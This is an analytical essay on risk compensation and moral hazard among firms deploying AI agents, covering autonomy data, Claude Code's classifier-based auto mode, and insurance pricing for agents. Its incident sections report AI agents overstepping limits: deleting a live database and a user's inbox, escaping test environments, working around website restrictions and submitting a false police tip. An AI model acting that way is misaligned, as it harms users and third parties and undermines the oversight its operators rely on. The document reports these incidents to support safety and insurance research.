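Compulsory insurance laws offer a test of moral hazard because they push uninsured people to buy cover. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states from 1970 to 1998 and found that traffic deaths rose when the share of uninsured drivers fell. They also studied no-fault laws, under which drivers claim on their own insurance and have less right to sue each other. They found that these laws raised deaths by about 6% by reducing what a careless driver might have to pay.

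Earlier studies of no-fault laws had produced estimates in both directions. Cohen and Dehejia point out that states adopting no-fault rules had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and that nobody had separated the two effects. To isolate the effect of insurance, they used only states and years without no-fault rules. Their estimate describes drivers who bought insurance because the law required it, and a firm that chooses to insure its AI agent may respond differently. Drivers who stayed uninsured may also have driven more carefully to avoid the police, which would make the estimate understate moral hazard.

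Monitoring appears to reverse some of this. In Jin and Vasserman's study of tracked drivers, the volunteers who became safer had agreed to be tracked briefly in return for a possible discount later. The study doesn't show whether they drove more safely because they knew they were being watched or because they knew the record would affect their price. Drivers who would refuse tracking might improve less.

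### Partly automated cars

Partly automated cars are more like AI agents than seat belts or brakes are, because they steer and keep their distance while the driver is supposed to supervise. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' crash-testing body, worked with MIT to lend cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Drivers whose cars could stay in lane by themselves were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once used to the system, they were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

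In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. The drivers learned the timing of the warnings and did other things between them. The institute also found no convincing evidence in insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes, although automatic emergency braking does prevent them.

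The drivers gradually supervised less after weeks in which nothing went wrong. The samples are tiny, and lane-keeping is sold as a convenience, so the drivers were not exactly offsetting a safety gain. Evans had a similar experience decades earlier. He thought his own greatest risk of a rear-end collision had come as a passenger in a car demonstrating an experimental radar brake, which was meant to prevent such collisions.

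### What separates large offsets from small ones

Evans describes every such case with one number, f:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict if nobody alters their behaviour. If f is 0, there is no offset; at −1 the offset is complete, and below −1 the measure backfires. In one test-track experiment, drivers had to cross in front of an oncoming car. A car with better acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74. A comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones suggests that the paint backfired. After adjusting for the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted crossings, apparently because the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behaviour justified.

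| Protection | Share of the benefit that users gave back |
|---|---|
| Seat belts, US states | Little or none, per mile driven |
| Safer stock cars | About a fifth |
| Better acceleration, test track | About three-quarters |
| ABS, Munich taxis | All of the fall in crashes, part of the fall in harm |
| Formula One cars, 1963–73 | All |
| Painted crossings | More than all |

These figures come from studies with very different designs, so only their rough order means much. That order rules out the theory of "risk homeostasis", which holds that drivers always return to a fixed level of risk and so implies that f equals −1 every time.

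How people respond to a protection depends partly on whether they notice it. Drivers feel better brakes and tyres and respond to them, but Evans found no case of a measurable response to a change that drivers could not see, such as a steel beam inside the door. A firm that has bought a sandbox or a fraud checker knows about it, so it is more likely to respond by giving its agents more autonomy. It may not notice when its model provider makes the model harder to fool, so it is less likely to offset that improvement by taking more risk. Responses to a change in how dangerous something feels can also fade. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell 40% but were back to normal after six weeks, according to *Building Speed*.

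Drivers may compensate more for safety measures that prevent accidents than for those that only make accidents less harmful. Evans argues that ordinary drivers respond far more to the likelihood of a bad outcome than to its severity, so a likely $20 fine slows them more than a remote risk of death. Seat belts reduce only the remote risk. The Oslo study tested this idea, and its results fit it, since drivers responded to ABS but not to airbags. Formula One drivers, for whom death was not a remote risk, responded more strongly to changes in the chance that a crash would kill them. Drivers in the Indianapolis 500, another top-level race, have died at about 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary drivers.

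How a firm responds to a safeguard probably depends on whether its managers can see the effect. A retailer sees false refunds in its accounts every month, so a checker that halves them is likely to change what the retailer lets its agent do. A safeguard against a once-in-a-decade failure changes nothing managers see, so they have less reason to respond to it or to buy it.

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that offsets look larger in racing than in ordinary driving, and larger in driving than in flying, mainly because of how much the user gains from taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while a commuter saves a minute or two. Most deployers are closer to the racing driver, because each additional task they give an agent saves wages.

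There is less evidence on whether risk compensation depends on who gets hurt. The head restraint protected racing drivers while pit crews and spectators faced more danger, as one would expect if people weigh their own injuries more heavily than other people's. But belted drivers on ordinary roads did not clearly kill more pedestrians. Deployers are an intermediate case, since they bear some losses themselves and others fall on customers or strangers. A fully insured driver can still break a leg, but nearly everything a firm stands to lose is money, which insurance can replace. Moral hazard could therefore be stronger among firms than Cohen and Dehejia found among drivers.

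**Who decides.** In Munich, the researchers chose the brakes and the taxi drivers chose how to use them. Similarly, a company's security team may install the containment while its customer service manager sets the refund cap. That manager gains from a higher cap and may never have seen the security team's estimate of what the checker misses. On most of these tests, a deployer looks more like a racing driver or a Munich taxi driver than a commuter wearing a seat belt.

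### Where firms differ from drivers

A driver who notices better brakes can start following the next car more closely within seconds. A retailer that wants to raise its agent's cap may have to wait for next year's budget, get approval from finance and security, and possibly justify the change to an auditor. A study that ends three months after a new safeguard arrives could therefore miss the offset.

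Approvals can also stop an offset altogether, because a firm can give someone the job of refusing requests for more autonomy. Drivers have no one with that job. But having many decision-makers doesn't always help. If ten departments each raise their own agent's limits a little, every request may look reasonable, and perhaps nobody will add up the total increase.

Firms calculate more than drivers do. Evans doubted that economists' models of weighing time against danger describe a drunk driver who might get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45, but he allowed that an employer paying a driver by the hour can easily value time. A retailer knows what a reviewer costs and roughly what false claims cost, so these models may describe its choices rather well, even though they describe motorists badly.

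A firm that trusts its containment can also expand its activity much more than a driver can, because it can run a thousand copies of its agent within a week. A driver can go a little faster and somewhat further, but is limited by the hours in a day. Road studies mostly leave out growth in activity, which could be the larger part of a firm's response.

Changes in the autonomy firms grant AI agents are easier to measure than changes in how people drive. Peltzman had to infer how people drove from how many died, and researchers still rarely know how fast a given driver was going. When a firm raises an agent's cap or drops an approval step, the change usually leaves a dated record.

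## How much autonomy firms grant agents in practice

Some records of how much autonomy users grant AI agents are now public, mainly for coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they turned the prompts off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%.

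The longest unsupervised runs also grew. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious users.

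Experienced users still supervised their agents, but they had switched from approving actions to monitoring them. They interrupted about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for new users. The retailer would be making a similar change if it stopped approving refunds and held them for a day instead. Monitoring works only while someone is watching, so it doesn't cover a long run that a user starts before going to bed.

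Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. It found that 80% had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% involved a person. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 67% of actions in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see checks that customers run in their own systems. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, while customer service, finance and online retail each made up a few percent at most, so the data provide little evidence about agents that issue refunds.

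Even in software, how much autonomy agents get seems to depend more on the individual employee than on company policy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how independently the agents worked on 11 kinds of task. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between tasks only 2%. For security and compliance work, 39% of developers gave their agents high autonomy, not far below the 53% who did so for testing. Nearly a third of the sample were freelancers, who have no company policy to follow. Still, in a firm with no rules about permissions, agents' autonomy probably varies from developer to developer.

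### What firms say in surveys

Surveys of managers also suggest that few firms have settled rules. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, one in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, which gives it an interest in a low figure, but managers have little reason to understate how well they govern, so the true share may be even lower.

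The finding that 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI is harder to interpret. A firm can slow adoption by approving more of what its agents do, which reduces their autonomy, but it can also run fewer agents or delay a purchase, which may not.

Firms also want insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of businesses wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 the Geneva Association, a think tank run by insurance companies, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six countries. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that covered generative AI, though their answers did not commit them to paying it. On a $20,000 policy, a 10% increase is $2,000. That would cover the expected claims of a retailer with a 1-in-100 chance of losing $200,000, but none of the insurer's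 costs.

Nobody appears to have published data comparing what firms let their agents do before and after buying AI insurance, so the evidence on moral hazard among deployers still comes from other kinds of insurance.

### Replacing approval prompts with an automatic check

There is more evidence on how firms respond to containment, because Anthropic has changed Claude Code's permission system and published the results. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

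In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. It lets routine actions proceed and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026, but large companies initially had to opt in.

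To compare human review with a classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Employees might do better, because they have more to lose when working on their own company's systems than the testers did in a test environment.

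Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the classifier caused that difference, and the safety systems flag both kinds of session equally often, a firm that switched to auto mode would have to run more than 2.6 times as many sessions to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), far short of that. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may differ in other ways. The calculation also assumes that each session carries the same stakes, but the self-driving company Nuro now uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

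Whether auto mode gives an agent more autonomy depends on how closely the firm supervised it before. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers to skip permission checks altogether. For those engineers, it adds containment and, if anything, reduces the agent's autonomy. A developer who had read every prompt carefully would be giving the agent more autonomy and losing a good human check. Anthropic's figures suggest that such careful developers are rare, but they are the people a firm would want in charge of its most important systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

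*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an independent study, tested such checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. This is compatible with the 89% figure because the tests measured different things. A command that would wipe a disk looks dangerous to anyone, whereas deleting some files is harmless or disastrous depending on whose files they are. A firm that expanded its agents' permissions because of the 89% figure would overestimate how well its containment prevents mistakes like deleting the wrong person's files.

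### Whether sandboxes make people less careful

Software practitioners come closest to admitting risk compensation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant an agent's request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment.

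Their response is sensible if the sandbox works, since a mistake inside it does little harm. It becomes dangerous when the sandbox has access that the user has forgotten about. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited partly through their own contacts, so the 82% shows that the response is common but doesn't measure how much extra risk anyone takes.

Wu and colleagues found a similar wish among developers. They asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy and analysed 175 answers. Two-thirds asked for agents that get the work right, and 59% asked for agents whose actions they could limit, see or undo. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". So developers expect to grant more autonomy if containment improves, as the refund model predicts.

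Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents with which safeguards they used, and none of the 110 comparisons was statistically significant. If safeguards led developers to grant more autonomy, those with more safeguards should have had more autonomous agents. A single survey could miss this effect, because cautious developers probably use more safeguards and also grant less autonomy, which would cancel it out. Early research on seat belts had the same problem.

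The survey shows that developers with more autonomous agents did not compensate by being more careful. Higher autonomy went with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not have checked it afterwards either.

### After an incident

When an agent causes a loss, firms usually respond by taking away some of its access. In the best-known case, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database for an app by the software investor Jason Lemkin. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was then using a single database for previews, testing and the live app. The deleted data was real, but the app was only a demonstration and Lemkin recovered the data. He lost about 100 hours of work.

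Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. In new apps, the agent's changes went to the development database, and a person had to move them to the live one. Replit now says the live database opens in read-only mode in its database tool.

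Replit removed its agent's direct access to the live database but let it work on a copy, which lowered the stakes while preserving most of the agent's autonomy. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company planned to restore some of the agent's authority through future updates that would let it help move changes into the live database. If Replit did this because the separation had made doing so safer, it would be risk compensation, and possibly a good decision.

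Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents during tests in which Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' usual cyber safeguards. In one, an outside company's test environment had internet access because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security conditions before returning to their previous work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

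In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on live websites, both in tests and in internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The Business Times reported that one form gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and that the police marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the damage minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also promised more monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

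The suspension came after Anthropic had deployed the new classifier, so in this case better containment did not immediately lead to more autonomy. The suspension still fits the idea that firms set autonomy according to how safe they think an agent is. Anthropic reduced access after learning that its tests were less contained than it had believed. This is the same reasoning as risk compensation, but in the opposite direction. Anthropic also had other reasons to act, because regulators and customers were watching.

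Hearing about other people's incidents doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than others did. One possible reason is that people who rely most on agents hear about more problems and also have the most prompts to approve. Publicity about failures may not be enough to make firms careful.

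### Other explanations for rising autonomy

Agents' autonomy has risen while containment has improved, as risk compensation would predict. At least four other things could have caused the same rise.

One explanation for the longer runs is that the models got better. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic notes that the longest runs lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and infers that capability was not the only cause. This is weak evidence, because users need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump.

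Habit can also lead people to give an agent more freedom in practice without deciding to. A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, even though neither the agent nor its safeguards had changed.

Competition probably also affects how much autonomy firms grant agents. One developer told Wu and colleagues that the agent created more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it". Developers who felt pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand.

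Finally, the users have changed. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showing signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If heavy users grant more autonomy and make up a growing share of all users, average autonomy rises even if no individual user grants more.

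The published figures don't show how much of the rise, if any, is risk compensation. The survey answers show that some respondents intend it, but measuring its size would take an experiment.

### A study that could isolate risk compensation

Anthropic's release of auto mode came close to being an experiment on how containment affects autonomy. Anthropic made auto mode the default for different plans at different times, so a researcher could compare customers who already had it with those still waiting. But auto mode replaces approval prompts with a classifier, so autonomy rises by design even if no customer decides to take more risk. Large companies also got it later than small teams, and the two groups differ in other ways.

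A better study would improve containment without changing any permissions. Suppose a company that sells refund agents to retailers develops a fraud checker that halves false claims at any refund cap. It randomly divides its customers into three groups. The first gets the checker with an announcement explaining how well it works. The second, which agreed in advance to receive some improvements unannounced, gets it in a routine software update. The third gets it in stages after a year.

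The refund model in which halving the loss rate raised the retailer's losses gives an idea of what the results might look like, in expected losses per retailer per year:

| Group | If retailers never respond to the checker | If retailers respond as in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Still waiting | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Has the checker, not told | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Has the checker, told | $4,000 | $11,100 |

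A better model or growing familiarity with agents would raise autonomy in all three groups, so neither would create a difference between them. The gap between the second and third groups would measure risk compensation. It would probably be an underestimate, because retailers in the second group would see fewer false refunds in their accounts, and some would eventually raise their caps too.

Competition between retailers could distort the comparison. If a retailer with the checker automates more and cuts its prices, a rival in the waiting group may raise its own agent's cap to keep up. Assigning whole local markets to each group, instead of individual retailers, would mostly avoid this.

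The researchers would need to record every change to caps, approval steps and tools, and how many refunds the agent decides alone. They would also need to split losses into the three parts Srivastava and Sah use: how often the agent fails, how often a failure gets through and causes harm, and how much the harm costs. If the checker stopped more false claims but retailers raised their caps, failures would cause harm less often but cost more when they did. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on how much a firm automates. The study could test this, since a higher cap may attract more fraudsters.

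The study should also record staff time saved and losses to customers. Without this data, it could show that retailers took more risk but not whether anyone was worse off. It should run for at least a year, since firms can be slow to change permissions.

Permissions are much easier to study than serious losses. If 20% of retailers would normally raise their cap during a year and the announcement increased that share to 40%, about 80 retailers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall in the yearly chance of a serious loss from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 in each group. With a smaller sample, researchers could instead measure frequent small losses, or submit false test claims and count how many the agent pays.

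Companies that sell agents are best placed to study this because they hold the permission records, while most users keep no log of what their agents do. But these companies have a stake in the result, since they would like to show that a safeguard works and may not want to publish evidence that customers offset its benefit by giving agents more autonomy. The researchers should therefore publish their plan in advance, and outsiders should analyse the data.

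Insurance renewal dates could provide an easier test of moral hazard. Insurers usually add AI exclusions when policies renew, and firms' renewal dates are spread over the year for reasons unrelated to AI. If cover encourages autonomy, firms that lost AI cover in January should have tightened their agents' permissions by summer more than firms whose policies renew in December. Researchers would have to ask each firm whether it knew about the exclusion.

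## How insurers can price an agent's autonomy

Insurance gives a retailer a reason to grant its refund agent more autonomy only if the extra autonomy adds little to the premium. Most insurers charge nothing extra for it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes technology companies buying professional liability cover with an AI endorsement, at a premium based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Insurers price cover for payroll software the same way. Removing the cap on an agent's refunds would not change any of these factors.

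### The refund model with a fixed premium

In the refund model, a retailer that bears all its own losses at a loss rate of 100 chooses autonomy of 0.33 and expects to lose $11,100 a year. Suppose it buys a policy that pays 80% of every loss for a fixed annual premium. The premium is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the decision. The retailer now counts only its own share of the losses, s, and maximises

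b·a − c·a²/2 − s·m·a²

which gives

a∗ = b / (c + 2·s·m)

With s at 20%, the retailer chooses autonomy of 0.71, and total expected losses rise to $51,000. The retailer's share is $10,200, slightly less than it lost without insurance, so it cannot tell from its accounts that the agent has become much riskier.

The insurer expects to pay the other $40,800. If it based the premium on the retailer's earlier behaviour, it charged only $8,900 before expenses and loses $31,900 a year. If it foresaw the change, it charges $40,800, and the retailer ends up $5,100 a year worse off than if it had never used the agent, whereas without insurance it gained $16,700. Both sides would prefer a policy priced for autonomy of 0.33, but once the retailer has that policy, it gains by giving the agent more autonomy.

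The insurer can solve this by basing the premium on the level of autonomy the retailer chooses. Suppose the premium is 0.8·m·a², the insurer's expected payout at that level. The premium and the retailer's own share then add up to m·a², so the retailer again faces the full cost of its decision. It returns to an autonomy level of 0.33 and pays a premium of $8,900.

To cover its expenses, an insurer that wants claims to be 60% of premiums has to charge about 133·a². The retailer then chooses an autonomy level of only 0.25, lower than it would choose without insurance. That reduction may be welcome if the agent's mistakes mostly hurt customers. If they mostly hurt the retailer, it gives up some useful automation in return for protection against a year of ruinous losses. The model doesn't count that protection as a benefit.

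To charge such a premium, the insurer has to know how much the agent may do and how often it goes wrong.

### Building a premium without claims data

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms, the cost of a failure, its chance per use and the amount of use, multiply to give the expected loss. The next three adjust that figure for the agent's design, its industry and the risk that one cause leads to losses for many policyholders. Dividing by one minus the margin adds the insurer's profit, though a real premium would also have to cover expenses.

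Suppose the refund agent decides 10,000 refunds a year, gets 2% wrong and loses $60 on each mistake, for an expected loss of $12,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1 for retail and by 1.2 for accumulation risk, then divides by 0.9 to leave a 10% margin, which gives a premium of $12,800. If the retailer drops the cap, and the agent then decides 30,000 refunds a year and loses $100 on each mistake, the premium rises to $64,000. An insurer that used the retailer's revenue to measure exposure would miss most of that increase.

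Few agents have caused insured losses, so each input has to come from somewhere else.

To estimate the severity of losses, Trout and colleagues suggest starting with what similar failures cost when people cause them, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record dollar amounts, so insurers would have to rely on their own files. Red-teaming also shows how bad a failure can get. If testers working hard to corrupt the agent can't make it send money to strangers, the insurer can assume a lower maximum loss.

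Insurers can estimate the probability of failure from ordinary performance tests, which show how often the agent fails at its normal work. These tests measure the current system, whereas claims records describe older ones. They also distinguish between agents that run on the same model with different safeguards.

Insurers usually estimate exposure from company size or revenue. Trout and colleagues want them to measure AI use directly, for example by the number of requests a firm sends to its model provider, much as some car insurers record driving. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones.

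The volume of requests is still a poor measure of autonomy. An agent uses about as much computing to send $2,000 as to send $20, and an agent that only answers questions may use more than one that sends money. Trout and colleagues list better signals that a model provider or cloud company might share with the insurer, including how often the agent makes payments or changes outside systems, whether its approval steps are working, and whether it has drifted from customer support into, say, financial advice. But a provider might not see the refund cap, which may be in the retailer's own payment software.

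**System specification.** This term covers features that probably affect losses, but by an amount nobody can measure precisely. They include whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. Safeguards belong here too, but the insurer has to avoid counting them twice. If the retailer's fraud checker was running during the performance tests, the measured failure rate already includes its benefit.

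Property insurers have long priced features this way. The Insurance Services Office scores American communities out of 105.5 on their ability to fight fires, and insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for agents. But an agent's score could go out of date faster than a town's, because a retailer can change its agent's permissions in an afternoon.

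### Pricing from records of what the agent did

An insurer can also look at an agent's logs, if the firm has kept them. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that pricing remains unsettled because audit trails are thin and agents don't behave the same way every time. Li gives the example of an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Afterward, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

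*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes "trace-economic underwriting", which estimates losses from such logs, or traces. It prices each episode (one customer's agent doing one task) because the same action can be harmless in one firm's test system and disastrous in another firm's accounts.

Software sorts every logged action into a class such as reading, writing, messaging, paying or deleting. It scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain its outcome is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly the log would tie any harm to the agent. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The software combines these scores into one for the episode, with extra weight on the worst actions, and converts it into a probability of loss. The insurer's expected payout depends on that probability, the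 value at stake, the deductible and the limit.

In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then converts a live database. Of its ten actions, only the program edit and the conversion change anything, and it runs the conversion without a trial. The estimated chance of a loss is 5.9% before the conversion and 22.1% by the end. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324 because it also includes a charge for unusually large losses.

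These figures depend heavily on how many actions get the extra weight. The example gives it to the single worst action, while the method's usual setting averages the worst fifth, which here means two actions. With the usual setting, the chance of a loss would be about 13% and the expected loss about $3,800. The example stops the agent for review when the chance of a loss passes 15%, so the conversion would be reviewed under the example's setting but not under the usual one.

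The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. When every customer using the same product paid the same premium, the premium differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. When premiums were based on traces, the average difference was $569. But the simulation generated each trace from the same hidden failure rate that determined the loss, with some noise added, so the traces were bound to be informative.

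The results were much less clear on real records. In 5,000 logs from coding agents, the method rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 68% for a neural network trained on the same logs. In customer service, the relationship between activity and risk may even reverse, because an agent that does very little may be failing its customers by refusing to act. An insurer would have to recalibrate the method before using it on a refund agent.

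The dollar amounts are also assumptions, based on public incidents because insurers have no suitable claims data. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels from the method unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but not that the amounts are right.

Another test compared pricing with control on 1,000 real coding logs. More accurate prices did not reduce large losses. Intervening when the agent's actions looked dangerous, for example by sending the task to a person, cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, and interventions took place in only 18.8% of episodes. However, the researchers assumed how much of each loss an intervention would prevent. Human review may also be unreliable, since testers whom Anthropic paid to approve commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

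The paper concludes that pricing transfers losses while control prevents them. That conclusion follows from the test's design, which replayed old logs, so no customer could respond to the price. In the refund model, an accurate price prevents most of the loss by giving the retailer a reason to choose 0.33 instead of 0.71. Nobody has tested whether real firms would respond that strongly.

The proposal also lets the premium change during a task, so it would respond to autonomy almost immediately. In the database example, the premium would nearly quadruple when the agent ran the conversion. The contract would keep charging at the level already reached, to stop customers from ending the task and restarting it just before the risky step.

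This pricing works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, such as a refund agent, because the insurer needs many comparable episodes to learn from. For general assistants that may do anything on an employee's computer, the paper advises insurers to wait until the agents have narrower roles or explicit caps. This would push firms towards narrower permissions if they wanted the cover badly enough.

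### Charging for each action

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes replacing annual liability cover with a charge for each risky action before the agent takes it. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) implements this in software. The contract gives the agent a reserve budget, and each risky action uses up an amount based on a cautious estimate of its possible cost. If the remaining budget is too small, the software substitutes a safer action, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. Refunds below a fixed cap use no budget, and a bigger budget does not raise the cap.

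Chen simulated a customer-service agent in five situations, including an ordinary return, a suspected fraud and a request to delete an account. Refusing a legitimate request counted as a loss, so blocking everything would not score well. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the software allowed, with riskier actions counting for more.

| Reserve budget | Authority released | Average loss |
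|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The last 37% of authority adds $250 to the average loss, nearly five times as much as the first 63%. This matches the refund model's assumption that losses grow faster than autonomy. A simple cap on each action released about 75% of authority with a loss of $287, roughly twice the loss under a budget that released slightly more authority. But Chen wrote the five situations and set their costs, so the results illustrate how the mechanism works and can't be used to estimate a retailer's savings.

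The risk also depends on the model behind the agent. Chen gave three language models access to a real test database through the same software, with enough budget to delete a table that was still needed. Two OpenAI models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. An insurer that charged the same premium for all three models would overcharge some customers and undercharge others.

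Firms would have reasons to game such a system, and Chen (2026) describes five ways to do it in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*. A retailer could split a $900 refund into five of $180, or route refunds through several accounts so each looks small. It could pick the substitute action after seeing the price, or insure a reliable model and run a cheaper one. It could also benefit from a model that often sends garbled requests, because requests the software can't read never reach the pricing step. In Chen's refund tests, Kimi-K2.5 sent garbled requests about 36% of the time, which would have made it look unusually safe.

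Chen proposes pricing all the accounts that one firm controls as a single total, charging a fee for unreadable requests, and setting penalties that make it more profitable to report the true model than a false one. The proofs are valid given their assumptions, but the one about split accounts assumes that the insurer can always tell which accounts belong to the same firm, and fraudsters have long evaded that kind of check.

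### Permissions or behaviour

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, would base the price mainly on what the agent has permission to do, especially whether it can start payments, write to outsiders, change live software, make decisions about people or control machinery. Trout and colleagues treat autonomy as one feature among several, but Zhu makes it a main rating factor because it affects both how often claims happen and how large they are. Zhu also wants the price to account for moral hazard, which has no separate term in Trout and colleagues' formula. The paper offers no rates and no tests, so it can help insurers decide what to ask but not how much to charge.

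Pricing by permissions and pricing by behaviour can produce very different premiums. Suppose the retailer removes its agent's cap, and for six months customers happen to ask only for small refunds. The traces look as safe as before, although the agent could now pay $9,000 to a fraudster who asked for it. A firm might also give an agent wide permissions for a single task that it does twice a year, and a premium based on permissions would charge the firm as though the agent used them every day. The insurer probably needs both measures, because permissions are more useful for estimating the worst case and traces for estimating the usual one.

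### Contract terms that respond to autonomy

An insurer that can't measure an agent's autonomy well enough to price it can still write a policy that discourages the retailer from expanding that autonomy. The table applies several policy terms to the refund model at a loss rate of 100. Unless otherwise noted, the policy pays 80% of losses for a fixed premium.

| Terms | Autonomy | Total expected loss |
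|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.33 | $11,100 |
| Fixed premium | 0.71 | $51,000 |
| Fixed premium, policy pays only 50% | 0.50 | $25,000 |
| Premium rises with autonomy | 0.33 | $11,100 |
| No cover if autonomy exceeds 0.50 | 0.50 | $25,000 |
| No cover if autonomy exceeds 0.33 | 0.33 | $11,100 |

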